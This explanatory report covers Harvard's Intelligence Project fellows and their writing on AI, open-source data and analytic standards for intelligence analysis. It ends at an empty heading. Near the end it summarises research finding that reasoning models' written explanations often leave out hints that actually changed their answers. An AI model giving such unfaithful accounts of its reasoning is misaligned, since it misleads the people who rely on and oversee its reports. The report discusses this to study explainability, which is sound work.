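# Fellows of Harvard's Intelligence Project on AI and Intelligence Work

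## How the fellowship works and who takes part

The Intelligence Project links intelligence agencies with Harvard researchers, faculty and students. It is part of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre within Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school. The project's main activity is the Recanati-Kaplan Fellowship, which brings serving intelligence officers from the United States and other countries to Harvard for an academic year. Former senior officials are affiliated with the project for longer. Members of both groups have written about what artificial intelligence (AI) and the growth of openly available data mean for intelligence work.

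The Belfer Center has hosted fellows since 2012. It launched the project a year later as the Defense and Intelligence Project, according to its press release *Rolf Mowatt-Larssen to Succeed Kevin Ryan as Director*. Ryan, the founding director, was a retired brigadier general and former defence attaché to Russia. His three successors all came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where all three had been station chiefs, the officers who run the agency's work in a foreign country. The first, Mowatt-Larssen, left in 2019. His successor, Paul Kolbe, had spent 25 years in the CIA's Directorate of Operations and then built an intelligence unit at the oil company BP, as the Belfer Center noted when it appointed him. Mark Pascale took over in July 2023, and Miner (2023), in *Mark Pascale Named Director of Intelligence Project*, names the political scientist Graham Allison as chair of the whole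 initiative.

Besides the fellowship, the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Project* page lists public seminars, publications and work with students. The work with students includes a non-credit study group each semester and QLab, which helps student founders at Harvard and MIT develop technologies with civilian and military uses.

### The fellowship year

The Belfer Center invites particular services to take part in the Recanati-Kaplan Fellowship, and each service nominates its own people, according to the centre's *Recanati-Kaplan Fellowship* page. Individuals do not apply on their own. Under the centre's fuller rules, the head of the agency should recommend candidates in the spring before the fellowship year begins. Candidates need a university degree and fluent English, and should already hold a leadership post or be moving into one. Both analysts and operations officers qualify. The centre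 must also approve each nominee. The Recanati-Kaplan Foundation pays for the programme.

Fellows arrive in mid-August and stay until 30 June. They audit courses at the Kennedy School and neighbouring institutions, carry out an independent research project, and meet visiting senior intelligence officials. They do not receive a degree. The stated aims are for fellows to learn applied history (using past cases to inform present decisions), broaden their skills, and prepare for senior posts.

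A fellow interested in AI can spend the year on it. In *Agile AI Partnerships*, Karen Matthews (2025) thanked fourteen professors, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the machine-learning researcher Finale Doshi-Velez. According to the Belfer Center's *2025 Center-Wide Activities*, the project also took its fellows to California in 2025 to meet people working on national security technology, and to Washington to meet senior officials.

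After June, the officer is evidently meant to return to the service. The centre's descriptions mention no formal duty to do so, but an agency has little reason to send a rising officer for a year of leadership training unless it expects that officer back. Matthews ended her acknowledgements by promising to carry the year's lessons into her "continued service".

The cohorts are small. In its annual report for 2021, the Belfer Center counted 16 fellows from seven countries and 12 intelligence agencies. Its *Annual Report 2023* gives 18 fellows for that autumn, again from seven countries and 12 agencies. Neither the centre's review of 2025 nor its announcement of new fellows and scholars (Belfer Center, 2026) includes a newer figure. In its 2019 profile of Mowatt-Larssen, the centre mentions fellows from the United States, France, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

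The fellowship brings working intelligence officers from several countries onto a campus, which raises the worry that they might spy on students. "It would be unacceptable for any intelligence officer to spy on students," Mowatt-Larssen, the project's director, said in the same profile, which describes no mechanism for enforcing this.

### Serving officers, former officials and guests

The project's fellows include both serving officers and former officials. A Recanati-Kaplan Fellow is normally a serving officer on leave from the agency that chose him or her. A Senior Fellow has usually left government. The Belfer Center's *Our Team* page describes the Senior Fellows as experienced former executives and leaders of the US intelligence community, the government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. James Clapper, a former Director of National Intelligence, has been on the project's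 roster. Mick Mulroy, whom the Belfer Center (2025) introduced as a Senior Fellow, is a retired CIA paramilitary officer and former Pentagon official. Kristin Wood, a former CIA officer who has written about open and commercial data, is also among the former officials.

People move between these positions. Kolbe became a Senior Fellow after serving as director, and Mowatt-Larssen was a Senior Fellow both before and after he was director. Recanati-Kaplan Fellows sometimes continue to publish with the project after their year ends. In July 2026, the project published a study of Hezbollah by Tal Cohen, whom the Belfer Center's *Intelligence Project* page calls an "Alumni Fellow".

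The project also hosts guests, who come for a seminar and hold no position there. It hosted nine in 2025. One was Aaron Brown, a former CIA operations officer and co-founder of the company Lumbra AI, who spoke about AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps and take actions themselves. Staff members usually write the summaries of these talks, so a page on the project's website may carry the byline of its coordinator, Hannah Fay, but report a visitor's opinions. An opinion about AI on the website is therefore not necessarily a fellow's, and it is even less likely to be the view of a serving officer or an agency.

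### What a serving officer can publish

Whether a fellow is a serving or former officer matters for how one reads their work. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) identifies Gerald McMahon only as a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, without naming his agency. A notice at the front attributes the views to him alone and disclaims endorsement by Harvard or any part of the government. Matthews's biography calls her a "DoD member" without specifying which part of the Department of Defense she belongs to. She interviewed 152 people but could not list all their names or organisations, so readers cannot judge whether the selection was fair. Talks at the Belfer Center held under the Chatham House Rule pose a similar difficulty, because participants may use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

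Rules on publication constrain these authors more than any disclaimer does. In the United States, people who have or once had access to classified intelligence must submit certain kinds of writing to the government before showing it to anyone without clearance, including editors, co-authors and peer reviewers. Serving officers submit their writing to their own agency. Since July 2024, Intelligence Community Directive 711 has set a common standard for the process. It covers unofficial writing that a "fully-informed person" with access might reasonably think contains classified intelligence or derives from it.

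Some officers thought this required them to submit everything, since no author can know what a fully informed person would conclude. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, responded with its *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025). Under the clarification, authors may publish without review if they have a factual basis for believing that a reasonable, informed professional would not consider the material classified, but they should submit it if they are in doubt.

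Agencies describe the duty in their own terms, sometimes more broadly. According to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* page, officers must submit anything related to intelligence that they intend to share with the public, including academic papers and speeches, and even routine requests may take weeks or months. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) exempts classwork and homework but not papers or theses meant for public release, according to its *Prepublication Review* page. A DIA officer could therefore write a paper for a Harvard seminar without submitting it for review, but would have to submit it before publishing it.

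The directive sets a target of 30 business days for reviewing most submissions and 90 days for long ones, but agencies may exceed both. *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, a Just Security essay that otherwise welcomes much of the reform, treats the lack of a firm deadline as the directive's worst failing. The essay argues that delay leads some authors to give up and lets an agency obstruct a critical text without identifying a secret in it. The timing is particularly awkward for fellows, because a 90-day review of a long manuscript would take up about three months of a ten-and-a-half-month fellowship.

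The effect of all this on the fellows' AI reports can only be inferred. McMahon's report appeared in June 2024, a month before the new directive, so any review would have followed his agency's earlier rules. He illustrates his argument with an invented espionage suspect who drives through red lights, and Matthews relies on published government frameworks and unnamed interviews. Authors who need permission to publish would be expected to make such choices, but many policy researchers without a security clearance write the same way. It is safer to conclude only that the absence of classified systems from these reports is not evidence of what the agencies have. The directive applies to people whose access to intelligence was sponsored by a US agency, so foreign fellows presumably follow their own services' rules.

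### From collection to the policymaker

Most descriptions of intelligence work trace a sequence that starts with a policymaker's question, such as whether a neighbouring state is preparing to mobilise. Agencies then collect material that might answer it, including reports from human sources, intercepted communications and satellite images. Only some of this material requires secret access. Open-source intelligence is produced from information that anyone can obtain openly, such as news reports, company records or social media posts. Commercially available information is data that anyone, including a government, can buy, such as the location records of mobile phones.

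Raw material of this sort is seldom usable as it arrives, so in the processing stage people and machines translate it, transcribe it, label what is in the pictures and make it searchable. Analysts then compare the results, decide what they probably mean, and write an assessment for the policymaker. McMahon quotes Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, as saying that this last step is meant to reduce policymakers' uncertainties, not to make their decisions for them. The policymaker's response usually raises new questions, which start the process again.

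Data overload occurs between collection and analysis, when more information comes in than analysts can read and assess. Collection can grow with every new sensor and purchased database, while the hours trained people have for reading grow slowly if at all. Some of the excess goes unprocessed. Faster processing doesn't remove the problem, because it can leave the same analyst with more searchable material and the same need to decide which items are reliable and which matter. Open and commercial data add to the pressure because their volume isn't limited by the difficulty of obtaining secrets.

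AI is used at both points. McMahon reports that by mid-2024, security and law-enforcement agencies were using or developing it to recognise faces and objects and to translate, and the FBI was using it to prioritise incoming tips. These are mostly processing tasks. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content on request, can also help at later stages by summarising a body of reporting or drafting part of an assessment. By mid-2024, the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, its unit for openly available material, had launched an internal tool similar to ChatGPT. McMahon sees the ability to create new information and insights as generative AI's distinctive advantage, but also as a risk to the integrity of analysis.

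### How much of the output concerns AI

Judging by the public record, little of the project's work is about AI. The Belfer Center's *Intelligence Research* page lists 81 publications by the project's staff, fellows and students, with McMahon's report featured at the top. McMahon's and Matthews's are the two full reports by Recanati-Kaplan Fellows devoted to AI, or about one publication in forty. The share that deals with AI may be higher, since other items may discuss it in passing or under less obvious titles.

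The total of 81 publications also suggests that few fellows publish through the project. It includes work by staff and students, while 16 to 18 fellows a year would add up to more than 150 in a decade. Early cohorts may have been smaller, and some fellows publish elsewhere, but much of their research at Harvard probably never appears in public.

The Belfer Center's own selections also include few items on AI. Its 2023 annual report put AI first among the topics it wanted fellows to engage with in 2024, but none of the four Intelligence Project items it highlighted for 2024 had a title about AI, and McMahon's report was not among them. For 2025 it highlighted three items, including Matthews's. The titles on the project's page in late November 2026 covered job-market terminology for intelligence work, a seminar on global competition and innovation, Hezbollah, and the origins of the Five Eyes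 alliance of English-speaking intelligence services. Other parts of the centre publish on AI regularly, so the small share is due more to how the centre divides its work and what fellows choose to study than to indifference to the subject.

Matthews's report is about how government agencies should adopt AI from private companies, so it too is less about intelligence than its origin might suggest. She argues that existing official guidance is too general to act on, and offers a procedure called FLEX, which takes a system through planning, design, testing, deployment and continuous improvement, with technical, operational and legal checks at each stage. A companion tool, SMART, is a grid that records how risky a use is, how closely it resembles other uses, and whether anyone has tested it, so that one team can reuse another's results. Reusing results is the more distinctive idea, but it depends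 on deciding when two uses are alike enough, since a system that passed its tests in one setting may fail in another.

Her four worked examples are autonomous mission planning, facial recognition for public safety, customer support and emergency response, none of which concerns intelligence analysis. Her sourcing is also uneven. Her list of government documents includes an article on AI in healthcare from the Drug Information Association, which has the same initials as the Defense Intelligence Agency. She discloses in her first endnote that she used several iterations of ChatGPT to rewrite her initial sections and appendices.

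## Using open and commercial data to find what secrets cannot show

Kristin Wood's work as a fellow deals more directly with intelligence than Matthews's report does. Wood spent 20 years at the CIA and left in 2015 as deputy director for innovation and technology at the Open Source Center, now the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. She became a non-resident fellow in August 2019, according to the Belfer Center's *A Conversation with Kristin Wood*. She discusses open sources most fully with Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, in Intelligence Matters' *Kristin Wood on the Intelligence Value of Open Source Data* (2023). The available transcript is machine-made, so its wording may differ slightly from what she said.

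Her central claim was that open sources could become the "int of first resort". An "int" is a type of intelligence, such as human reporting or intercepted signals. Analysts would look first at what anyone can find or buy, then turn to satellites, intercepts or spies for what they still needed. She called secret collection vital and did not expect open sources to replace it.

For most of her career, Wood said, open material had been "garnish on a plate". She could not recall one notable open-source report from her first 15 years or so. Since then, phones, online shopping and electronic payments had made much more of it available. Open data costs less than launching a satellite or training an officer in a language and posting them abroad, and it arrives almost at once. It is also easier to share. If purchased data supports the same conclusion as a secret informant, an agency can show an ally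 the data and keep the informant hidden.

One of Wood's examples is weaker than it appears. Before the Iraq war, she worked on whether Saddam Hussein had a role in the 11 September 2001 attacks. She told Morell that phone data from the militant Abu Musab al-Zarqawi and his associates would have let analysts map their network and give policymakers better answers. But the market in phone-location data barely existed then, and such a map would show who was in touch with whom, but not whether Saddam had ordered anything.

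Morell asked what share of the intelligence mission open sources could support, and Wood gave no number. Pulju (2024), in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, reports estimates from two officials at a CIA-hosted roundtable in June 2024. Jason Barrett, ODNI's executive for open-source intelligence, put the share at 60 to 70 percent of US requirements, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official suggested as much as 80 percent. Both men ran open-source programmes, and Pulju gives no method for either figure.

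### Public data, purchased data and five obstacles

Wood divided open sources into commercially available information and publicly available information, which people can find without paying. Her example of public information was Google searches for symptoms such as loss of smell, which showed where Covid-19 was spreading before the US public health agency knew. Her examples of commercial information included phone locations, data from cars and a railway's record of train arrivals. She warned that specialists do not fully agree on the boundary between the two.

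She then described several obstacles to using this material, starting with the culture of secrecy. Officers with clearances read classified reports all day in closed rooms, so they come to favour those reports and don't get to know the open internet well. Purchasing is slow, since a contract can take a year or more and getting the product into a classified system adds further delay. The Open Source Enterprise is also tiny for its task. Wood compared it with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has about 15,000 people working on imagery and mapping, but declined to give the Enterprise's own size. Most of the expertise is outside government. She later added that open-source officers in different agencies have no standard training or career field.

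Maria Robson-Morrow, on the Intelligence Project's staff, had made a similar point about training in the Belfer Center's *Intel community weighs role of open source intelligence amid Ukraine conflict* (2022). She thought private companies often train analysts more thoroughly in open sources because the companies have no classified reports to rely on.

Wood's own evidence on outside expertise is thinner. She told Morell that McDonald's, Starbucks, Disney and Dow all have open-source units that help them understand the world. Most of this claim reappears in *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), a report to which she contributed text. But the titles in its supporting footnote are about Starbucks's "open-source agronomy", Disney's open-source software, and a cotton-dyeing process that Dow and Ralph Lauren made public, not intelligence units. Large companies do employ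 intelligence analysts, but these references don't show how good they are.

### A consortium instead of an agency

Morell asked whether the government should take the Open Source Enterprise out of the CIA and build a new agency. Wood thought this would take too long. Congress would have to pass a law and fund the agency, new leaders would have to write plans and find offices, and existing agencies would have to give up hundreds of staff. She preferred a consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that the government funds to find and invest in technology for intelligence agencies. The consortium would work on unclassified networks, its staff would not need security clearances, and it would bring in many competing suppliers instead of picking one.

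She described the wider arrangement as an archery target. The agencies' existing open-source units are in the bullseye, and the consortium surrounds them. Companies with no tradition of intelligence work, such as private equity firms and retailers, are further out, followed by think tanks, whose publications AI could sift. Independent investigators are in the outermost ring. They include Bellingcat, which uncovered the role of Russian military intelligence officers in the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England.

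In December 2023, Wood and William Usher, a retired CIA officer, named the proposed body "Os-N-Tel" in *The Intelligence Community 'Can' Tackle Open-Source Data in a Hyper-Connected World*, published in The Cipher Brief. It would be a division of In-Q-Tel that found and vetted companies, handled their contracts and gave sellers a single point of entry. Wood and Usher expected it to deliver products within a year. Four months later, Usher and colleagues presented it as a separate non-profit and as a bridge to a full open-source agency. They kept Wood's argument about speed but dropped the idea that a consortium could be a lasting substitute for such an agency.

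At the 2024 roundtable, Wood estimated that $20 million might be enough to run the consortium at first. Data purchases would presumably cost extra. Pulju lists several objections: a small body might change little, its savings would be uncertain, it could drift into marginal topics, and working with so many outsiders would increase the risk from foreign spies.

### Measuring sanctions with financial AI

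Wood's most detailed example of private-sector analysis was a financial AI firm that she did not name. She said it gathers text, audio and video about every publicly traded company in the world. Its models turn this material into a profile of each company, which she called its "DNA", and investors use the results to choose what to buy. When Wood asked about national security, the firm applied the same approach to Russia. It could estimate how much sanctions had shrunk the economy, down to individual companies and their locations. It also found that Russian assets looked cheap, but that bargain hunters were staying away because they were unsure about the war and Russia's leader.

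Wood did not explain how the company got from the profiles to the estimate. Results for listed companies leave out private firms and much of the state sector. Even a correct figure for the fall in output would not isolate the effect of sanctions, because the war, energy prices and the departure of foreign businesses also affected Russia. The company would also need to estimate what would have happened without sanctions. Share prices measure what investors will pay for shares, rather than output.

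Wood gave no percentage, margin of error or comparison with another estimate. Her evidence of the system's skill was its chief executive's statement that it performs as well as the investor Warren Buffett. Even if that is true, picking stocks well does not show that a model can measure sanctions.

The company's other use of the model is easier to trust because an investigator can independently check each lead against company records. Wood said it could spot businesses whose revenue did not match their sales, or whose directors sat on several boards. It also found companies, many of them originating in China, that won US technology funding, folded, and then competed for more under a similar name.

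The company was probably 3AI, which gave a talk on "Geopolitical Evaluation Using Financial AI" at a seminar Wood led in November 2022. The Belfer Center's *Open Source Intelligence for National Security* also lists C4ADS, Altana AI, Zero Trafficking, Public Democracy and Faculty AI. Speakers from the six organisations, who were guests rather than fellows, shared 90 minutes of presentations, with 25 minutes for questions.

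Harvard's student newspaper covered the event in *Company Executives Discuss National Security, Artificial Intelligence at Belfer Center Seminar*, by Gonzalez-Espinoza, Chung and colleagues. Hassan Salamony, a co-founder of 3AI, said that companies' financial data had produced "very, very interesting findings" about regions affected by war and sanctions, but the article does not include them. Samuel Curet of Zero Trafficking described a more concrete method, in which investigators trace a trafficking business back to the criminal network behind it, then use what they know of that network against its other activities.

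Wood had a commercial interest in the subject. The seminar page identifies her as chief executive of Grist Mill Exchange, a marketplace that sells commercial data to government. Its listing with the reseller Carahsoft offers data in "hours or days instead of months or years", which would address the slow purchasing she later named as an obstacle. When Morell introduced her in 2023, he said she had founded and led a company serving the government, but did not name it. Officials without a product to sell also complain about purchasing, so her diagnosis does not depend on her word alone. Her preference for a consortium of vendors deserves more caution. By June 2024 she was running a games start-up, and INSA's *Kristin Wood* describes her as Grist Mill's former chief executive. In April 2025 Grist Mill presented its services to a House subcommittee, according to the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner's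 *OSINT Subcommittee Chair Wagner Holds Industry Roundtable on Open-Source Intelligence* (2025).

### The case for a separate agency

In 2019, four years before he interviewed Wood, Morell argued for a new agency in *Foreign Affairs*. He and Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, wrote that leaving open-source work in the CIA was like "keeping the air force within the army". *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024) quotes their argument that open sources will never get enough attention or money inside an agency that prizes secrets.

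Sue Gordon took a position closer to Wood's in September 2019, soon after stepping down as principal deputy director of national intelligence. Breaking Defense reported that she thought AI could find patterns people cannot see, but only if agencies gave it large amounts of varied data. She saw the habit of letting whoever collected the data decide who could use it as an obstacle. For unclassified data, she suggested "creating something outside" the intelligence community, an independent centre of innovation.

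At the 2024 roundtable, Usher argued for an agency that would buy and share data for the whole intelligence community, set standards and employ mostly people without clearances. In their comparison, the organisers put its size at 2,000 to 3,000 people and its cost at more than $1 billion. Emily Harding, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wanted to strengthen the existing units instead and expand their use of AI tools such as OSIRIS, which summarises and translates open material. She thought a new agency would be disruptive and no more likely to get enough money or authority. Sam Gordy, who was president of the US arm of Janes, a company that sells open-source intelligence, proposed handing nearly all open-source work to private companies.

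Much of this disagreement depends on why agencies favour secrets over open sources. If the cause is slow contracts and poor tools, Wood's consortium could help years before an agency opened. If intelligence leaders will always put secrets first, they could neglect the consortium's products as easily as they neglect their own units. The budget evidence favours the second explanation. Randy Nixon, director of the Open Source Enterprise, told the roundtable that open-source budgets had been falling while the volume of information grew rapidly. However, he and Barrett acknowledged that agencies may record some of the spending under other headings.

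Nixon also thought many participants defined open sources too narrowly. Print, radio and television still supply much of the most useful material, he said, and agencies take it for granted because his organisation and its predecessors have provided it free since 1941. Favere, who spent 15 years in that organisation, said the public debate ignores questions that practitioners argue over, such as how much preparation data needs before analysts can use it, and whether the craft should be based on data analysis or on knowledge of languages and cultures. She considered AI promising but also a "shiny object" that deserves scepticism. Wood's proposal offers little on these questions, even though she had worked at the Open Source Center.

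These articles in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, are the clearest public response to Wood's work. They show that people inside the agency took her consortium seriously as an option, but not that anyone adopted it. Her influence on official language is harder to trace. The intelligence community's March 2024 open-source strategy also uses the phrase "the INT of first resort", but the Army had adopted a nearly identical phrase in 2023.

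### Privacy

In an interview quoted by The Record, Morell said some commercial data is so valuable that agencies would keep it "in a safe" if they had collected it by traditional methods. Privacy advocates object to government purchases of such data, arguing that if it is that revealing, the government should need a court's permission to obtain it.

ODNI's own advisers warned in a 2022 report, quoted by The Intercept (2025), that purchasable data covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as information that agencies could once have collected, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. They nevertheless concluded that the intelligence community "cannot willingly blind itself to this information". ODNI's 2024 rules require agencies to assess the origin and sensitivity of data before using it. But agencies need to document their use of sensitive data only "to the extent practicable",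 and can skip this in urgent cases.

Wood mentioned court permission when she discussed the FBI's use of location data after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. She said analysts could also remove names and study broad trends such as migration. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told The Intercept that AI makes it easier to re-identify people in such data. Removing names would not work for some of Wood's own examples, since analysts have to know which phones were al-Zarqawi's to map his network.

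A consortium could make the legal problem worse. Favere reports that Jeffrey Stoff, another former CIA officer who favours the model, argues that limits on collecting Americans' data prevent intelligence agencies from matching what private companies can do. A civil libertarian would see those limits as protecting Americans, and would oppose the plan because it lets an outside body get around them. Wood and Usher proposed staffing Os-N-Tel with experts in privacy law, which would help only if those experts could refuse a purchase.

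### What agencies had built by late 2026

The government has not created an open-source agency or Os-N-Tel, but it has tried to build a shared system for buying data. In August 2024, ODNI asked for papers on a "data cooperative", as Smith (2024) reported in *ODNI Wants to Enhance IC's Commercial, Public Data Access*. In April 2025, it invited companies to build the Intelligence Community Data Consortium. ODNI's *Solutions Solicitation* (2025) describes agencies buying the same data several times and buying "exorbitantly priced" licences for platforms they rarely use.

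Under the plan, agencies would send their requests to a contractor called the consortium manager, who would combine them, pool the agencies' money and negotiate with vendors. Analysts would search the data through an unclassified website. As much of the data as possible would stay on the vendors' computers, so agencies would not pay to store copies. Like Wood's clearinghouse, the system would have many suppliers and one point of entry. But ODNI would oversee it directly, and its main purpose would be to buy data, whereas Wood also wanted outside analysis.

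Procurement documents seen by The Intercept also made vendors partly responsible for judging whether their own data was sensitive, which Ayoub thought would weaken the safeguards. An ODNI spokesperson said the project would cut duplicate contracts and uphold Americans' rights, but did not answer when asked whether it would sell access to data on US citizens. The trade site Intelligence Community News lists no winning bidder announced by ODNI, so the consortium may never have started work.

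Other shared systems exist or are planned. The Space Force already buys commercial space data through a contractor-run Global Data Marketplace, according to GAO's *DOD Has Opportunities to Improve Its Use of Commercial Data* (2026). In October 2026, ODNI asked companies for ideas on a platform for economic and financial data, with first use expected in 2027 or 2028. MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform* lists sanctions among the platform's subjects. The platform would also link records of the same company under different names, which could help catch the renamed firms in Wood's example.

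Congress has moved more slowly. Defense One (2025) reported that the House's intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 included major open-source reforms, and that data vendors such as Babel Street lobbied to keep them. Legislators dropped the reforms from the final law. The House Intelligence Committee tried again in 2026 with a bill that would make agencies disclose their open-source budgets and staffing, and would require an evaluation of how AI could help manage collection, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

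A shared portal could also expose the searches of all 18 intelligence agencies to a single intruder. In November 2026, the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open sources. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), a security adviser said that analysts' searches can reveal US priorities and blind spots even when the data itself is public. Morell had told Wood that before the raid on Osama bin Laden, the CIA asked for open-source reports on several Pakistani cities to hide its interest in Abbottabad.

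## Testing AI output against the rules for intelligence analysis

Wood's proposals are about how agencies obtain open data. McMahon studied a later step, when an analyst uses a generative AI tool to interpret the collected material. He asked whether the analyst can still follow the rules for US intelligence reports.

Those rules came out of a failure. In 2002, US agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, Congress told ODNI to put someone in charge of the integrity of analysis, and in 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203. The present version, ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine analytic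 tradecraft standards, under which analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty;
3. distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the analysis matters to the reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports;
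8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

Under the directive, an analyst who writes "likely" must mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Agencies must regularly review their own reports against the directive's standards, but analysts do not always apply them. A practitioner who had written and edited thousands of assessments reported in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the probability framework. A fair test of an AI tool would compare its output with what analysts actually write, as well as with the directive.

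### Facts, characterisations and judgments

McMahon examined two of the nine standards: separating evidence from judgment, and analysing alternatives. He thought they were the easiest to test with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. He derived ten conditions from these standards that a tool would have to meet.

His example is a surveillance team's report that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. These are facts, but "drove evasively" is a characterisation because it attributes a purpose to the driving. The tool must be able to report what the team saw without adding such a label. It must also show which words come directly from the team's report, and cite the report so that the analyst can check it and reproduce the finding.

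The tool may still interpret the driving if it keeps the interpretation separate and gives grounds for it. For example, it could suggest that the suspect was trying to detect or shake off watchers if it cites a source describing how people do this. The analyst can then decide whether that source is reliable and fits the case.

The tool must also keep its assumptions consistent and update them when new information arrives. McMahon imagines a later report showing that someone else was driving the car, which should lead the tool to revise its findings. This is a good test because the whole interpretation depended on the assumption that the suspect was driving. ICD 203 requires analysts to state such an assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

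Next, the analyst asks the tool to judge what the activity means for the investigation, and to distinguish the information in its library from its assumptions and judgments. The tool must keep to this format every time. Its judgment must be plausible and fit the evidence.

Under the last three conditions, the tool must offer another plausible explanation, separate facts from assumptions there too, and say why it is less persuasive than the main one. McMahon does not give an alternative for the driving example, but the suspect might have been drunk or lost. Under ICD 203, analysts should also identify indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely, such as whether the suspect went on to a secret meeting. McMahon left indicators out to keep his criteria simple.

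He reports no test of any tool. A footnote mentions a "recommended experiment", but the report gives no procedure or results, and he concludes only that AI tools "may well be able to meet these standards". Someone else could use his conditions to test a tool by giving it a file of invented surveillance reports, asking it the same question many times, and counting how many citations support the claims attached to them. They could then add the report about the other driver to see whether the tool withdraws the conclusions that depended on the old assumption.

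Passing would not show that the tool's judgments were right. Generative AI can write plausible text even when it is wrong, so plausibility is a weak test. McMahon accepts in an endnote that following tradecraft standards is different from performing well. He also leaves out the standard on uncertainty, although a confident tone is one of the easiest ways for a tool to mislead its user.

### McMahon's remedies

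McMahon's main proposal is to add a paragraph on generative AI to ICD 203's requirement of objectivity. Analysts who use such a tool would have to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The directive already tells analysts to describe their methods, and they could include a note on how they used AI. McMahon thought such a note would be unreliable, because analysts may not know which of their material AI has already processed.

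He also wanted basic AI training for all intelligence staff and a standing working group to study how AI affects the standards. He said agencies should build tools that meet the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) principles for explainable AI. These principles require a tool to give evidence or reasons for its output in terms its user can understand, and its explanation must accurately reflect how it produced the output. The tool must operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

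Finally, he proposed a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. One committee would write scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during an international or domestic crisis. Another would examine how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure and recommend ways to prevent one. Both would include people from outside the agencies. This may be the most practical of his ideas, because the agencies could do it without first agreeing on what independent judgment is.

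### Whether judgment stays independent

McMahon feared that analysts would let the tool's output replace their own judgment. He relied on two experiments with other professionals. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use the AI model GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster, and the quality of their work was more than 40 percent higher. Another task, designed to be beyond the model's abilities, required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes that changed what the figures meant. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

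Dell'Acqua's earlier working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), describes an experiment with 181 recruiters who assessed job applications using AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, accepted its recommendations more readily, and were less accurate than those with the worse one.

Models have improved greatly since then, so the consultants' results are a poor guide to which tasks AI does badly now. The recruiters' results may have become more relevant, because they suggest that people check less as their tools get better. Neither experiment involved intelligence analysts, who are trained to challenge their own conclusions and whose reports go through several reviewers.

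A reviewer would probably struggle to check whether an analyst's judgment was independent. McMahon's wording requires analysts to explain their reasoning, but an analyst can explain reasoning that came from the tool and sincerely believe it. If the tool offers three explanations for the suspect's driving, the analyst will probably choose among them, and a reviewer could not tell from the report that nobody had considered a fourth.

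Colleagues influence analysts too, and McMahon points out that analysis is collaborative. But colleagues often disagree with one another, whereas a tool that everyone uses can lead them all to the same mistake. Analysts could partly guard against this by writing down a provisional judgment before they consult the tool. A reviewer could then see how far the tool had changed their minds, but not whether the change was justified. This step would also take up some of the time that AI is meant to save.

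Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, that digital systems that reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. He thinks these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If he is right, an agency that counted only the mistakes in finished reports would notice the problem late.

### What happens before and behind the answer

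McMahon deliberately limited his new paragraph to analysts' judgments and left out the data that AI processes beforehand. A rule that covered every search and translation would be unworkable. But processing can also determine a judgment. If a model ranking the surveillance reports puts the one about the other driver far down the list, the analyst may never read it. The analyst could then reason independently and still be wrong, and would unknowingly have fallen short of ICD 203's requirement to use all available sources.

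A different weakness of explainable tools is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, it did 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

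Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for the tools that agencies use today. But the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can leave out what determined the answer. In McMahon's example, a tool's explanation might cite the one-way street as grounds for suspicion when the word "espionage" in the analyst's question had determined the answer.

Citations are more dependable because an analyst can check whether the surveillance report supports a judgment without knowing how the model reached it. Most of McMahon's ten conditions require this kind of support, so the finding weakens them less than it weakens his call for tools that explain their own workings.

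### Treating AI as a source

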